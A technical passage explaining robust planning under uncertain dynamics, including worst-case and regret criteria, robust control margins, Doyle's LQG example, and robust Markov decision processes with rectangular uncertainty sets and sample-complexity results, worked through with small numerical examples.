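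The worst-case criterion picks the slow crossing because its lowest return is 4, while the other policies' lowest returns are 3 and −20. The criterion needs a list of possible floors but no probabilities. However, the slow crossing returns 5 points less than probing on nine days out of ten, and only 1 point more on the tenth. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) object more generally, in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, that worst-case policies can do poorly in most possible scenarios.

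The best policy depends on which set of possibilities the worst case is taken over. Suppose the designer has a record of 100 independent days, 10 of them wet, and is unsure only about the probability of a wet floor. With two outcomes the Weissman radius is 0.27, so this probability could be as high as about 0.24. At that value, the fast crossing averages 2.9, the slow one 4 and probing 7.6. Probing is therefore best in the worst case over plausible probabilities, although going slowly is best in the worst case over floors.

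Xie and colleagues similarly train one treatment policy on a patient population that an adversary can shift. They compare it with a rule from a clinical trial, which pauses the drug when the blood marker falls below half its original value and resumes it when the marker returns to that value. In the simulator, the average time before the disease progressed was 29.6 months under the trial's rule and 50.4 months under a policy trained for the average patient. The policy trained against the adversary did almost as well as the average-patient policy in the original population, and much better when the disease dynamics shifted. So training for robustness need not sacrifice much performance when nothing shifts, although every patient in these comparisons was simulated.

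Regret is how much less return a policy gets than the best policy for the actual dynamics. On a dry floor the best possible return is 10, so going slowly has a regret of 6. On a wet floor the best is 4, so going fast has a regret of 24. Probing has a regret of 1 on either floor, so it is the minimax regret policy, the one whose largest regret is smallest.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trace these criteria to older decision theory in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Wald proposed the worst-case rule and Savage minimax regret. Laplace proposed treating the possibilities as equally likely if there is no reason to do otherwise. Here, that would give averages of 6 for probing, 4 for slow and −5 for fast.

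Dennis and colleagues argue that regret is a better criterion than the worst case when some situations are hopeless. Suppose the floor might also be flooded, in which case the robot loses 30 whatever it does. Every policy then has a worst case of −30, so the worst-case criterion gives no reason to prefer one over another. Every policy has zero regret on a flooded floor, because nothing better was possible, so the choice based on regret is still to probe.

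Minimax regret also has a weakness, because adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the others is best. Without the probe, the largest regret is 6 for slow and 24 for fast, so slow is the better choice. Adding a sprint that earns 40 on a dry floor and loses 1,000 on a wet one raises those figures to 36 for slow and 30 for fast. Fast is now the best choice, although the sprint itself is ruled out by its largest regret of 1,004. When slow and fast are the only options, the best policy is also random, and a robot that goes fast one time in five has a largest regret of 4.8. Grand-Clément warns that such randomised policies can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance in health care.

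Optimising for tail risk is a compromise between optimising for the average and for the worst case. The usual measure of tail risk is conditional value at risk, the average return over some worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 10 per cent, the average is −20 for fast, 4 for slow and 3 for probing, so the designer chooses to go slowly. For the worst 20 per cent, half of those outcomes occur on a dry floor, so the averages become −5, 4 and 6, and probing is best. Probing becomes better than going slowly once the fraction exceeds 12 per cent.

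This measure is also equivalent to a worst case. Ou and Bi describe a result by Osogami that equates a risk-sensitive objective of this kind with the worst case over a set that limits how far each probability can rise. When the measure averages the worst 20 per cent of outcomes, each probability can rise to at most five times its nominal value. In the example, the chance of a wet floor can therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives the same averages of −5, 4 and 6.

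A designer could also maximise the return that a policy achieves with some stated probability, which is called a chance constraint. At 90 per cent, the fast crossing is best by this criterion, because it earns 10 on nine days out of ten. It would still be best if a fall reduced the return by a million, so the criterion is a poor choice when some failures are much worse than others.

The choice of criterion may hardly matter when the uncertainty is small. In the simulations in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an algorithm that could choose between nominal and robust policies tended to pick a nominal one when the uncertainty was small relative to the required accuracy, and a robust one as the uncertainty grew. The policies it picked kept meeting their target, while the nominal policy got worse.

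### When adapting pays

Probing and then choosing a speed is a small example of an adaptive policy. Without the probe, the best average is 7. A robot that always knew the floor's condition would average 9.4, so a designer who maximises the average can gain at most 2.4 from this information.

It has no value to a worst-case designer here, because the wet floor is the worst case and crossing slowly is already the best response to it. In the earlier courier example, however, learning improves the worst case too. If p is fixed at either 0.1 or 0.9, each road is bad under one of the two values. A courier who learns from the first few trips does better under either value than one who keeps choosing by coin toss.

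Adapting helps only if the agent can identify the latent parameter from what it observes. If the probe is right only 80 per cent of the time, probing averages 6.8, which is worse than going fast without probing. The probe must be right at least 82 per cent of the time to do as well. The agent only has to learn what affects its choice. In the water tank, a weak heater and a large volume of water have the same effect on b, so the controller can set k correctly without distinguishing between them. But if the temperature stays exactly on target, the controller makes no corrections and learns nothing about b.

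The parameter also has to change more slowly than the agent learns. Suppose the floor's condition may be redrawn between the probe and the crossing, again with probability 0.9 of being dry. If this happens more than about half the time, going fast without probing is better. If the floor stays the same for ten crossings, one probe serves for all of them and the average rises to 9.3 per crossing. The simulated cancer patients are closer to this case, since the policy gets a reading every 28 days and the disease takes years to progress. However, Xie and colleagues note that a real patient's dynamics may change during treatment.

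Finally, the agent has to survive the mistakes it makes while learning. Without a probe, the robot can learn about the floor by crossing it fast and seeing whether it falls. If the floor stays the same for ten crossings and a fall subtracts 20 from the reward, this strategy earns an average total of 92, compared with 40 for going slowly every time. If the first fall destroys a robot worth 1,000, the average drops to −10. Probing first would still earn 93, so a safe way to learn that reduces the reward only slightly can make adapting worthwhile even when trial and error is not.

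Some mistakes are easier to prevent if people can check the policy before it is used. For medical decisions, Rigter and colleagues prefer a policy computed in advance to Bayesian methods that adapt during use, because regulators have to examine the policy before deployment. The probing rule adapts to the floor, but a regulator could still check it in advance because it has only two possible outcomes. A policy that keeps revising its estimates over thousands of steps has too many possible histories to check one by one.

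## Fixed controllers with a guaranteed margin for model error

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs fixed policies for uncertain dynamics. The usual aim is to prove that the control loop stays stable under all the possible dynamics in the uncertainty set.

### One loop with an unknown gain

The water tank's temperature error stays where it is if the controller does nothing. An upright pole is harder to control, because a small tilt grows by itself. Suppose an error grows by 20 per cent per step when left alone, so that

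x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t),

where u is the action and b is a latent parameter somewhere between 0.5 and 2. With u = −kx, each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − bk. Stability again requires a factor between −1 and 1, so bk must be between 0.2 and 2.2.

A designer who believes that b = 1 picks k = 1.2, which removes the whole error in one step. If b is really 2, the factor is −1.2 and the error grows. The loop is stable over the whole range of b if k is between 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the limit when b is smallest, and 2.2/2 = 1.1, the limit when b is largest. Setting k = 0.96 gives the best worst case, because the factor is then equal in magnitude at both ends of the range.

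| b | Factor with k = 1.2 | Factor with k = 0.96 | Factor with k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.72 | 0.2 |

With k = 0.96, the error shrinks by at least 28 per cent at every step, even if b jumps within its range from one step to the next. A controller that estimates b while running could respond faster when b is steady, but its estimate would have to keep up with such jumps.

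No such k exists if the range of b is too wide. The conditions k > 0.2/b_min and k < 2.2/b_max are compatible only if b_max is less than 11 times b_min. If b can be anything from 0.5 to 5.5, for example, k would have to be both above and below 0.4. There is also no such k if the sign of b is unknown, because bk has to be positive, and a correction that helps when b is positive pushes the wrong way when b is negative.

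The factor of 11 depends on how fast the error grows. If each step multiplies the error by p, the limit is (p + 1)/(p − 1), which is 41 when the error grows by 5 per cent per step and 3 when it doubles.

The limit also assumes that the controller reacts only to the latest error. The controller u(t) = 0.8 u(t−1) − 0.4 x(t), which also uses its previous action, keeps the loop stable for every b between 0.1 and 9.9, a ratio of 99. Replacing 0.8 with values closer to 1/1.2 brings the ratio closer to 121, the square of 11. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula which implies that no fixed linear controller can reach 121 in this loop, however much it remembers. The paper also proves that switching between linear rules on a repeating schedule does not help.

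Limits of this kind depend on the plant. *Non-Euclidian Metrics and the Robust Stabilization of Systems with Parameter Uncertainty* (Khargonekar and Tannenbaum, 1985) shows how to compute the largest ratio that one linear controller can cover for a continuous-time plant with one input and one output. This ratio depends only on how the plant diverges without control and on features that limit how strongly a controller can act, such as initially moving the wrong way. If the plant lacks at least one of these problems, the ratio has no upper limit, according to *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023). The worked loop has both problems because its error grows and each action takes a step to have any effect.

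### Margins for gain and delay

Engineers usually describe robustness by how far the plant can depart from the nominal model before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the plant's response can be multiplied while the loop stays stable. With a nominal b of 1, the margin is 0.17 to 1.83 for k = 1.2 and 0.21 to 2.29 for k = 0.96. *Gain Margin*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, gives the rule of thumb that a loop should stay stable if the response halves or doubles. The best gain for b = 1, k = 1.2, fails this test, while k = 0.96 passes.

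The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate. The most common cause of such lag is a time delay. In the worked loop, a one-step delay in the readings changes the stability condition to 0.2 < bk < 1. With k = 0.96, the loop stays stable if there is a delay and b = 1, or if there is no delay and b = 2, but it is unstable if there is a delay and b is only 1.05. A designer who expects both a delay and changes in b must keep k between 0.4 and 0.5, where the error shrinks slowly.

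Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, give a similar example in continuous time. Their loop tolerates either 3.6 times the nominal gain or a lag of 29 degrees alone, but a gain increase of about 23 per cent combined with a lag of about 23 degrees makes it unstable. They recommend the disk margin, which measures the smallest combined change in gain and lag that destabilises the loop. They also warn that automated design over a rich class of controllers can improve the gain and phase margins separately while making the loop more fragile to combined changes in gain and lag.

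### Small gain and H-infinity design

The small-gain theorem gives a condition under which the error block from the previous section, an unknown but bounded addition to the nominal model, cannot destabilise the loop. If two stable systems feed each other and the product of their largest amplifications is below 1, the combined loop is stable, because a signal shrinks each time it travels round the loop.

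We apply the theorem to the worked loop with the midpoint of the range, 1.25, as the nominal b. The true value is then 1.25(1 + δ), with δ between −0.6 and 0.6, and the error block adds δu to the action u. If the block adds w, then x in the nominal model moves by 1.25w at the next step, and the controller with k = 0.96 responds with −0.96 × 1.25w = −1.2w. The nominal loop therefore multiplies the size of the block's output by 1.2, and the block multiplies the size of the resulting action by at most 0.6. The product is at most 0.72, which is below 1, so the loop is stable.

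The theorem allows δ up to 1/1.2, or about 0.83, which gives the same range of b as before, from 0.21 to 2.29. Besides a wrong value of b, it covers an actuator that responds more weakly to large commands, or one whose strength varies over time, provided that what the block adds never exceeds 83 per cent of the command.

H-infinity design looks for the controller that makes the H-infinity norm as small as possible. A stable linear system turns a steady oscillation into another of the same frequency, with a larger or smaller amplitude, and the norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies. In the worked loop with b = 1.25, the smallest norm that any stabilising linear controller can achieve is 1.2, and k = 0.96 achieves it. No such controller can therefore tolerate an arbitrary error block larger than 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent.

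Real designs usually weight frequencies differently, because models are seldom equally accurate at all frequencies. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model that engineers used for control design. The model fits well at low frequencies, but at higher ones the drives differ from it in gain and lag. A designer can allow for this by requiring the loop to amplify less at frequencies where the model is poor.

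### Several errors at once

A machine with several motors has several places where the model can be wrong. Testing one motor at a time can give a false sense of safety, as an example in Seiler and colleagues shows. They use a simplified model of a spinning satellite with two inputs. Let f₁ and f₂ be the factors by which the real inputs differ from the nominal ones. When both are positive, working out the closed loop gives the stability condition

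f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0.

If either factor is exactly 1, the second term vanishes, and the satellite is stable for any positive value of the other factor. Each input tested alone therefore has an infinite gain margin. But if one input is 10 per cent weak and the other 10 per cent strong, the left-hand side is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 and the satellite is unstable.

The structured singular value, written μ, is a way to find such combinations. The designer lists the separate error blocks and where each one enters. At each frequency, μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of such errors that brings the loop to the edge of instability, so a large μ means that small errors can destabilize the loop. For the satellite, μ peaks at about 10, and the guaranteed range when both inputs can vary independently is only 0.905 to 1.105.

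The plain small-gain theorem could handle two errors by lumping them into one block. But that block would include cases in which a fault in one motor affects the other, and the designer might reject a good controller because of errors that can't occur. Keeping the blocks separate avoids this but makes the calculation harder. Computing μ exactly is difficult, so engineers use algorithms that give upper and lower bounds, and they base the guarantee on the upper bound.

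### An optimal controller with almost no margin

In one important case, a controller designed only for good nominal performance also has a guaranteed robustness margin. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the average of squared errors plus squared effort for a linear plant whose full state is measured. Postlethwaite (2000), replying by email to an engineer's question, gave the standard guarantee for continuous time. Each input is guaranteed to tolerate any increase in gain, a reduction in gain of up to half, or a phase lag of up to 60 degrees. Digital versions approach these margins as their sampling rate increases.

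The guarantee covers only errors at the inputs. Holmberg's *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins of Linear Quadratic Regulators"* discusses an example in which a linear quadratic regulator has an arbitrarily small margin against changes in the plant itself. The paper that presented this example also proposed a remedy, but Holmberg found that the remedy did not stabilise even the nominal plant.

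Most controllers can't measure the full state. The standard solution is to add a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the nominal model and corrects it with each noisy measurement. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise, the filter gives the best estimate of the state, and feeding that estimate to the LQR gives the lowest possible expected cost. The combination is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this controller has no guaranteed margin.

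Doyle proved this with a plant that has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The controller receives only y and must minimise the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The disturbance w has intensity σ, and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the difference between the measured and predicted y.

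Now suppose that the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes. One condition for stability is

1 + (1 − m)df > 0, or m < 1 + 1/(df).

Since f and d are always above 4, an actuator that is 6.25 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable. With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10 and the margin is 1 per cent. With q and σ near 10,000, it is about 0.01 per cent. Increasing q and σ further makes the margin arbitrarily small, although the controller remains optimal for the nominal plant.

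The filter's model uses m = 1, so if the true m is different, its prediction is wrong whenever the controller acts. The filter and the regulator both react to the resulting error, which is why m − 1 is multiplied by both of their gains. A large q raises the regulator's gain by penalizing error more heavily, and a large σ raises the filter's gain by giving the latest measurement more weight than the prediction.

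Optimality does not guarantee a margin, because the cost is an average over disturbances and measurement noise on a plant with m exactly 1. Performance at m = 1.01 has no effect on that average, so the optimisation will reduce the margin by any amount if doing so lowers the nominal cost even slightly. The same applies to a reinforcement learning policy trained in a single simulator. Some optimal policies have good margins, but a designer has to check the margin of each one.

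Doyle suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise. This makes the filter worse at estimating the nominal state but can make the loop more robust.

### What the margin costs

Feedback can't reduce disturbances at every frequency. In the worked loop with b = 1 and k = 1.2, suppose a disturbance d(t) adds directly to the output. The output is then d(t) − 1.2 d(t−1). The loop reduces a constant disturbance to 20 per cent of its size, but amplifies a disturbance that changes sign at every step to 220 per cent. With the gentler k = 0.5, the loop reduces the constant disturbance less, to 67 per cent, and amplifies the alternating one less, to 129 per cent.

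This trade-off follows from Bode's integral, named after Hendrik Bode, who studied feedback amplifiers in the 1940s. Let |S(ω)| be the factor by which the loop multiplies an output disturbance of frequency ω. For this loop and any stable linear controller that stabilises it,

(1/2π) ∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = ln 1.2,

where the integral runs from −π to π. The average on the left is fixed, so pushing |S| down at some frequencies must raise it at others. For a plant that is stable by itself, the right-hand side would be 0 and the two effects would balance exactly. Here the total is positive because the controller also has to fight the 20 per cent growth.

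A designer who minimised only the peak of |S| for b = 1 would choose k of about 0.37. The loop would then multiply disturbances of every frequency by 1.2, and it would be unstable if b = 0.5. The choice of what to minimise therefore matters a great deal in H-infinity design. *The Simultaneous Optimization Problem for Sensitivity and Gain Margin* (1990) reports that maximising the gain margin conflicts with minimising |S| for plants with the kind of limit described earlier. The controller with memory, for example, tolerates any b from 0.1 to 9.9, but at b = 1 it amplifies some disturbances about 17 times, and its own errors shrink by only about 2 per cent per step.

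A modest margin can add much less error. Suppose an independent random disturbance enters the example loop at each step. The average squared error is then proportional to 1/(1 − (1.2 − bk)²). For each b, the table shows how far this error is above its minimum, which a designer who knew b could reach with k = 1.2/b.

| True b | Extra squared error with k = 1.2 | Extra squared error with k = 0.96 |
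| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 56% | 108% |
| 1 | 0% | 6% |
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 6% |
| 1.8 | 1,176% | 39% |
| 2 | No limit | 108% |

If b is 1, the robust choice performs 6 per cent worse, but it avoids a loop that is barely stable when b is 1.8 and unstable when b is 2.

### When it pays to trust the estimate

The column for k = 1.2 also supports the opposite approach, which is to estimate b and treat the estimate as exact. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. If the true b differs from the estimate by a fraction e, the extra squared error is about 1.44e². An error of 10 per cent in the estimate adds 1.5 per cent, and an error of 1 per cent adds 0.014 per cent.

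In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved that this holds for linear-quadratic problems in general. If the errors in the estimated dynamics are at most ε, and ε is small enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's cost exceeds the optimal cost by at most a constant times ε². Dean and colleagues had earlier designed a robust controller for which the corresponding bound is proportional to ε. Estimation error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so 100 times as much data reduces the first bound by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

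The argument for trusting the estimate therefore depends on how small the error ε must be. Mania and colleagues say that guaranteeing stability requires a much smaller ε for their controller than for the robust one, and they conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. Experiments by Dean and colleagues had shown the same pattern. The nominal controller performed better than the robust one when errors were small but was more fragile when they were larger.

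The theorem's threshold is very cautious. One of its bounds contains the fifteenth power of a number that grows with the size of the matrices in the problem. For the worked loop with b = 1 and equal weights on squared error and squared effort, that power is about 11 million. Unless the bound's unstated constant is tiny, the theorem covers only errors in b well below 0.001. Yet the optimal gain for those weights, about 0.79, keeps the loop stable for any b from 0.25 to 2.77. A designer would therefore learn more by computing the margin directly.

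The result also covers LQG controllers. Mania and colleagues explain that this is consistent with Doyle's proof that no single margin holds for all problems, because their constants depend on the particular problem. In Doyle's plant with q = σ = 60, an actuator that is more than 1 per cent too strong makes the loop unstable, so the extra cost can grow with the square of the error only below that point.

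A precise estimate also does not protect against later changes in the plant. If an engineer measures b = 1 to within 1 per cent and sets k = 1.2, the controller loses almost no performance at first, but the loop becomes unstable if b doubles.

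## Planning for the worst case in a Markov decision process

Robust control mainly aims to keep a feedback loop stable. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) applies worst-case planning to decisions that involve no such loop, such as how hard a factory manager should run a machine. The manager cares about how much the machine earns before it breaks.

Let R(π, P) be the expected return of policy π under dynamics P, and let U be the uncertainty set. The problem is to find the policy that achieves

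max_π min_{P ∈ U} R(π, P).

This resembles a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imagined adversary then picks the dynamics in U that give that policy the lowest return. If U contains the real dynamics, the policy's expected return cannot fall below this minimum. Grand-Clément notes that if U comes from data and has a 95 per cent chance of containing the real dynamics, the guarantee holds with at least that probability.

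Ou and Bi trace worst-case planning to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Most early models set linear limits on the transition probabilities, which required a lot of computation and produced very cautious policies. In 2005, Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui introduced sets of transition probabilities based on statistical distances and showed how to adapt value iteration, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, to the worst case. Ou and Bi also give a reason to distrust nominal estimates. If a designer picks the policy with the highest estimated return, its actual return will on average be lower than the estimate, because overestimated policies are more likely to be picked.

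### A machine that may break

Suppose a machine can run hard, which earns 10 per step, or gently, which earns 7. Under the nominal model, it has a 10 per cent chance of breaking after each hard step and 5 per cent after each gentle one. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, the value v of a machine that always runs hard satisfies v = 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, where one factor of 0.9 is the discount and the other is the chance of surviving the step. This gives v ≈ 52.6.

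The designer is unsure of both breakdown probabilities and thinks they could be as high as 30 per cent for running hard and 10 per cent for running gently.

| Policy | Value under the nominal model | Value in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always run hard | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| Always run gently | 48.3 | 36.8 |

Running gently, the robust choice, earns 8 per cent less than running hard if the nominal model is right, but 36 per cent more in the worst case. The decision depends on the limits the designer sets. If the breakdown probability of running hard could not exceed about 19 per cent, running hard would be better even in the worst case.

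### The robust Bellman equation

Comparing every policy in this way is impossible in a large problem, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Ordinary MDPs avoid this with the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. The robust version adds a minimum over the uncertain probabilities:

v(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

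Here r is the reward and U(s,a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s. Robust value iteration solves the equation as follows:

1. Start with any guess for the values, such as 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in U(s,a) that makes the expected reward plus the discounted next value as low as possible.
3. In each state, take the action for which this lowest figure is highest, and use that figure as the state's new value.
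4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change.

Step 2 is easy for some sets. With an L1 ball and a reward that does not depend on the next state, the program sorts the next states by value and moves probability from the most valuable to the least valuable until the total change reaches the ball's radius. For the machine, the program uses the highest breakdown probability, so each iteration compares 10 + 0.9 × 0.7 × v with 7 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v.

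| Iteration | Run hard | Run gently | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 20.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 32.9 | 36.4 | 36.4 |

The first three iterations correspond to planning one, two and three steps ahead. Over such short periods, running hard is better even in the worst case, because a breakdown costs little future income. From the fourth iteration on, running gently is better.

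Each iteration multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ. Grand-Clément also gives a stopping rule. If an iteration changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), every value is within ε of the correct one. For example, if γ = 0.9 and no value changes by more than 0.01, every value is within 0.1 of the correct one.

### Two kinds of rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst distribution separately for each state and action. This is valid if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, meaning that any possible distribution for one state and action can occur together with any possible distribution for the others. The machine's set is sa-rectangular because the two breakdown probabilities vary independently.

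An s-rectangular set also lets each state vary independently of the others, but it can link the actions within a state. The courier's two roads are linked because they cannot both be bad at once, so tossing a coin raised the worst-case return from about 0.5 to 2.4 when p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. An sa-rectangular version of the set would allow both roads to have a success rate of only 10 per cent at the same time. The worst-case return would then be 0.5 for every policy, and the coin toss would appear to give no benefit.

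For an s-rectangular set, the policy must assign a probability to each action before the Bellman equation takes the minimum over the possible dynamics. Randomizing helps because dynamics that are bad for one action may be good for another. Grand-Clément shows that the policy never needs to mix many actions if the uncertainty is simple, and that two are enough when a single unknown number determines the dynamics in a state. The best probabilities can still be irrational. In one of his examples, with two states and two actions, the policy must choose one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. For an sa-rectangular set, there is always an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state.

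### Two places with the same friction

Many latent parameters affect several states at once. Suppose a robot has to push a box across a floor and then climb a ramp made of the same material. The box slides more easily when friction is low, but the robot climbs better when friction is high. Let the friction f be between 0.2 and 0.8. The push succeeds with probability 1 − f and the climb with probability f, and the robot attempts the climb whether or not the push worked. Each success earns a reward of 10. The robot could instead take a detour that always earns 6.

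Ignoring discounting, the direct route earns 10(1 − f) + 10f = 10 on average, whatever the friction f. But a rectangular set allows the friction to be 0.8 during the push and 0.2 during the climb, so the worst-case return falls to 2 + 2 = 4. The robust policy therefore takes the detour, giving up 40 per cent of the return to protect against a combination of frictions that cannot occur.

Requiring the same f in both places would break the step-by-step calculation. The Bellman equation assigns one worst-case value to each state, but the friction that is worst for the push is best for the climb. The right action in one state can even depend on where else the agent might have started, so there may be no single policy that is best for all starting conditions. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible starting states that share a parameter. If the agent is certain to start in the second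 state, it should always take the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should take that action only half the time when it starts in the second.

### Why the general problem is hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so a fast method for every such problem would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Goh and colleagues that uses one of these problems, deciding whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

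In the proof, a traveller starts at home and earns 1 on every visit home, including the first. The traveller has no choices. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities for the roads into each town must sum to 1. This condition links the states, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular.

The adversary lowers the return by making the traveller come home as late as possible. Under the condition, the traveller visits all the towns it keeps returning to equally often in the long run, so with n towns the average time between visits home is at most n steps. Random variation in that time only raises the discounted return. The return therefore cannot be lower than 1/(1 − γⁿ), and the adversary can reach this bound only if the map has a complete tour. For five towns and γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.44 if there is a tour and higher if there is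 not. A fast method for computing worst-case returns would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a map has a tour.

A rectangular set removes this difficulty because the adversary's problem becomes an ordinary MDP. In each state, the adversary chooses among the possible transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

### Dynamics that change during use

So far, the adversary has chosen the dynamics once and kept them. Suppose the courier knows that p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The courier can pick a road by coin toss on the first trip, then keep to that road if it worked or switch if it did not. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees a return of 4.3, compared with 2.4 for tossing a coin every day.

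The advantage disappears if p can change before every trip, because yesterday's result then doesn't help predict today's. It also disappears if p is constant but can take any value between 0 and 1, because the worst value is then 0.5, which makes both roads equally good and leaves nothing useful to learn. More generally, when an s-rectangular set is closed and contains every mixture of its members, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal.

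Grand-Clément also shows that such a policy has the same worst-case return whether the dynamics stay fixed or change at every step within the set. A policy from robust value iteration is therefore protected against friction that changes halfway through an episode, as long as it stays within its limits. But the method does not make use of a parameter staying constant, such as the stiffness of a gearbox, while an adaptive policy could learn its value.

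The two kinds of rectangularity also correspond to different assumptions about what the adversary knows. Ou and Bi explain that an sa-rectangular set amounts to an adversary who sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities, while an s-rectangular set amounts to one who must choose them before the agent acts. Neither assumption naturally describes a wet floor, because the floor does not respond to the robot.

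When the set is not rectangular, changes in the dynamics over time can make a large difference to the worst-case return. Consider a system with two states that earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The dynamics may always send it to the first state, always send it to the second, or be any mixture of the two. If the dynamics can alternate, the system can move at every step and earn nothing. If they must stay fixed, the return is at least about 5 with γ = 0.9. A designer who assumes that a shared parameter is constant needs good evidence for it, because the guarantee may not hold if the parameter changes.

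### Attempts to reduce the caution

R-rectangularity is one way to link states while keeping the calculation simple. Every transition distribution is a mixture, with fixed weights, of r underlying distributions, or factors, which can vary independently. The same factor can appear in many states, much as the same friction affects both the push and the climb.

Grand-Clément and colleagues found that this model works with the Bellman equation only if rewards do not depend on the next state. In that case, a rectangular set gives the same worst-case returns and the same optimal policies, so the model does not reduce the caution. This is because the worst choice for a factor is the one that leads to the least valuable states, and that choice is the same wherever the factor appears. The states never conflict as the push and the climb do, so linking them does not restrict the adversary.

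*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a single limit on the total error across all states and actions. With two uncertain numbers and the usual Euclidean distance, the possible errors form a circle, and the smallest rectangular set around them is a square. The corners of the square represent large errors in both numbers at once. The circle fills 79 per cent of the square, but with ten uncertain numbers the corresponding ball fills only 0.25 per cent of its box. These percentages measure how many extra models a rectangular set includes, but not how much return a designer loses by planning for them.

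Kumar and colleagues simplify the problem by dividing the total error among the states and actions. Each division gives an sa-rectangular set, and the adversary picks the worst division. Within each set, the worst dynamics shift probability between next states in the same pattern for every state and action, and only the size of the shift varies. For a problem with ten states and two actions, the adversary has to choose 30 numbers instead of 200.

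They argue that the usual proof of NP-hardness does not apply to their sets, because it needs many separate constraints and their sets have only one. This removes one obstacle but does not prove that the problem is easy, and they call it only "potentially tractable". Their method also assumes that the total error is too small to make any probability negative. Strictly, this excludes models with impossible transitions, such as a model of a machine that can never work again once it breaks.

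### How many samples robustness takes

A designer who has a simulator but no table of probabilities must estimate the nominal model from samples. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies how many samples this takes, assuming that the designer can sample the next state for any chosen state and action and that the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

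For an ordinary MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of the best takes roughly SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a robust MDP with a total variation ball of radius σ, they found that the number is roughly

SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²).

This number is never larger than for an ordinary MDP. With σ = 0.2, it is half as large when γ = 0.9 and one twentieth as large when γ = 0.99. The worst case always moves some probability from the best next states to the worst one, which keeps the values of good and bad states closer together, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

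The result is different for a set based on the χ² divergence, Σ (p − p̂)²/p̂, which gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes. With a radius σ near 1, the robust problem can take about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the ordinary one. If a machine's nominal probability of breaking down is q, the highest probability within the set is q + √(σq(1 − q)). With σ = 1, this is 0 if q = 0, but about 1 per cent if q is 1 in 10,000. If the machine earns 10 per step and γ = 0.9, a 1 per cent chance of breakdown lowers the worst-case value from 100 to about 92. The designer therefore needs enough samples to tell whether a breakdown happens once in 10,000 steps or never, a difference that an ordinary planner could safely ignore.

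In *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General L_p Norms*, Clavier, Shi and colleagues (2024) extended the favourable result to a wider family of distances for both kinds of rectangular set.

These results assume that the learner can sample any state. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved that in some problems, an agent that can gather data only by acting in the nominal environment cannot learn a good robust policy efficiently. For example, if the nominal machine never breaks, an agent that practises on it never learns how to repair it. They also gave an efficient method for problems in which the worst state has a value of zero, because the agent then has nothing to learn about that state.

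### Using neural networks

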